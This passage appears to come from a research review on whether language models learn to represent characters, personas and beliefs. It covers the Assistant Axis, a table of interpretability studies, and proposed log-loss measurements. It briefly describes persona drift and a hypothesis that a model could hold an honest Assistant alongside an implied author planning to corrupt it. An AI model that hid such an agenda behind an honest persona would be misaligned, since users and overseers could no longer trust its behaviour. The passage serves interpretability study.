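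- **The Assistant Axis.** *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space with the default Assistant at one end. Some prompts push a model away from that end, and it can also drift away in certain ordinary conversations. By Marks and colleagues' account, emotional conversations can have this effect, and steering far enough makes a model seem to forget that it is an AI.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they think it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights characters the model already had. They also suggest that a model might represent an honest Assistant and, separately, an implied author who plans to corrupt that character later in the story. Knowing the character would then not be enough to predict the text.

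### What came from prediction alone

| What researchers found | Network | Trained only to predict text? | Did changing activations change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of encyclopedia author (Andreas) | Small recurrent network | Yes | Yes |
| Truthful and untruthful agents in arithmetic (Joshi and colleagues) | Small transformers | Yes | Not reported |
| Characters' beliefs (Zhu and colleagues) | Two chat models | No | Yes for one direction, hardly for another |
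| Characters' beliefs (Prakash and colleagues) | Three chat models | No | Yes |
| Users' attributes (Chen and colleagues) | One chat model | No | Yes |
| Toxic persona (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | No, but the features came from pre-training text | Yes |
| Assistant Axis (*The Assistant Axis*) | Chat models and their base models | Both | Yes in chat models |

The clearest results come from toy data. The results on real language come mostly from chat models, and later training can change a model's predictions even for text outside the chatbot's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model continued with the outcome for the harmless task 88% of the time and the outcome for the harmful task 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%, which is the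 right prediction for a coin flip.

Evidence also suggests that chat models inherit many of their representations from pre-training. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the chat model made from it. The Assistant Axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. But Marks and colleagues warn that inherited representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are. A full account of a model's workings would remove that bias, but Anthropic's interpretability team has found one difficult to achieve.

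In another example from Marks and colleagues, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for. In the continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues say that producing this requires modelling what both characters believe and want. That may well be true, but the fourth step of the objection is that such modelling isn't required, and a good continuation alone can't settle the question.

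### Beliefs and log loss

For the encyclopedia, one can calculate how much knowing an author's beliefs lowers log loss. It is unclear whether anyone has measured this for a real language model by relating its representations of beliefs or personas to its log loss across model sizes or training checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues leave the development of belief representations during training to future work. Prakash and colleagues studied models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters to find a mechanism rather than to see how it changes as loss falls. Wang and colleagues' remark about lower loss concerns fine-tuning on thousands of examples that share the same fault and are very unlike ordinary text.

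The closest thing to a trend with model size appears in models' answers rather than their activations. On TruthfulQA with an ordinary prompt, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones, but a later study found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. One would expect the early decline if models were getting better at predicting what people commonly write.

Researchers could use the interventions to make the missing measurement, by removing a belief direction from a base model and recording how much its loss rises on ordinary text. They would need to examine the loss on individual tokens because, as with the detective novel, a large effect on a few tokens would hardly change the average.
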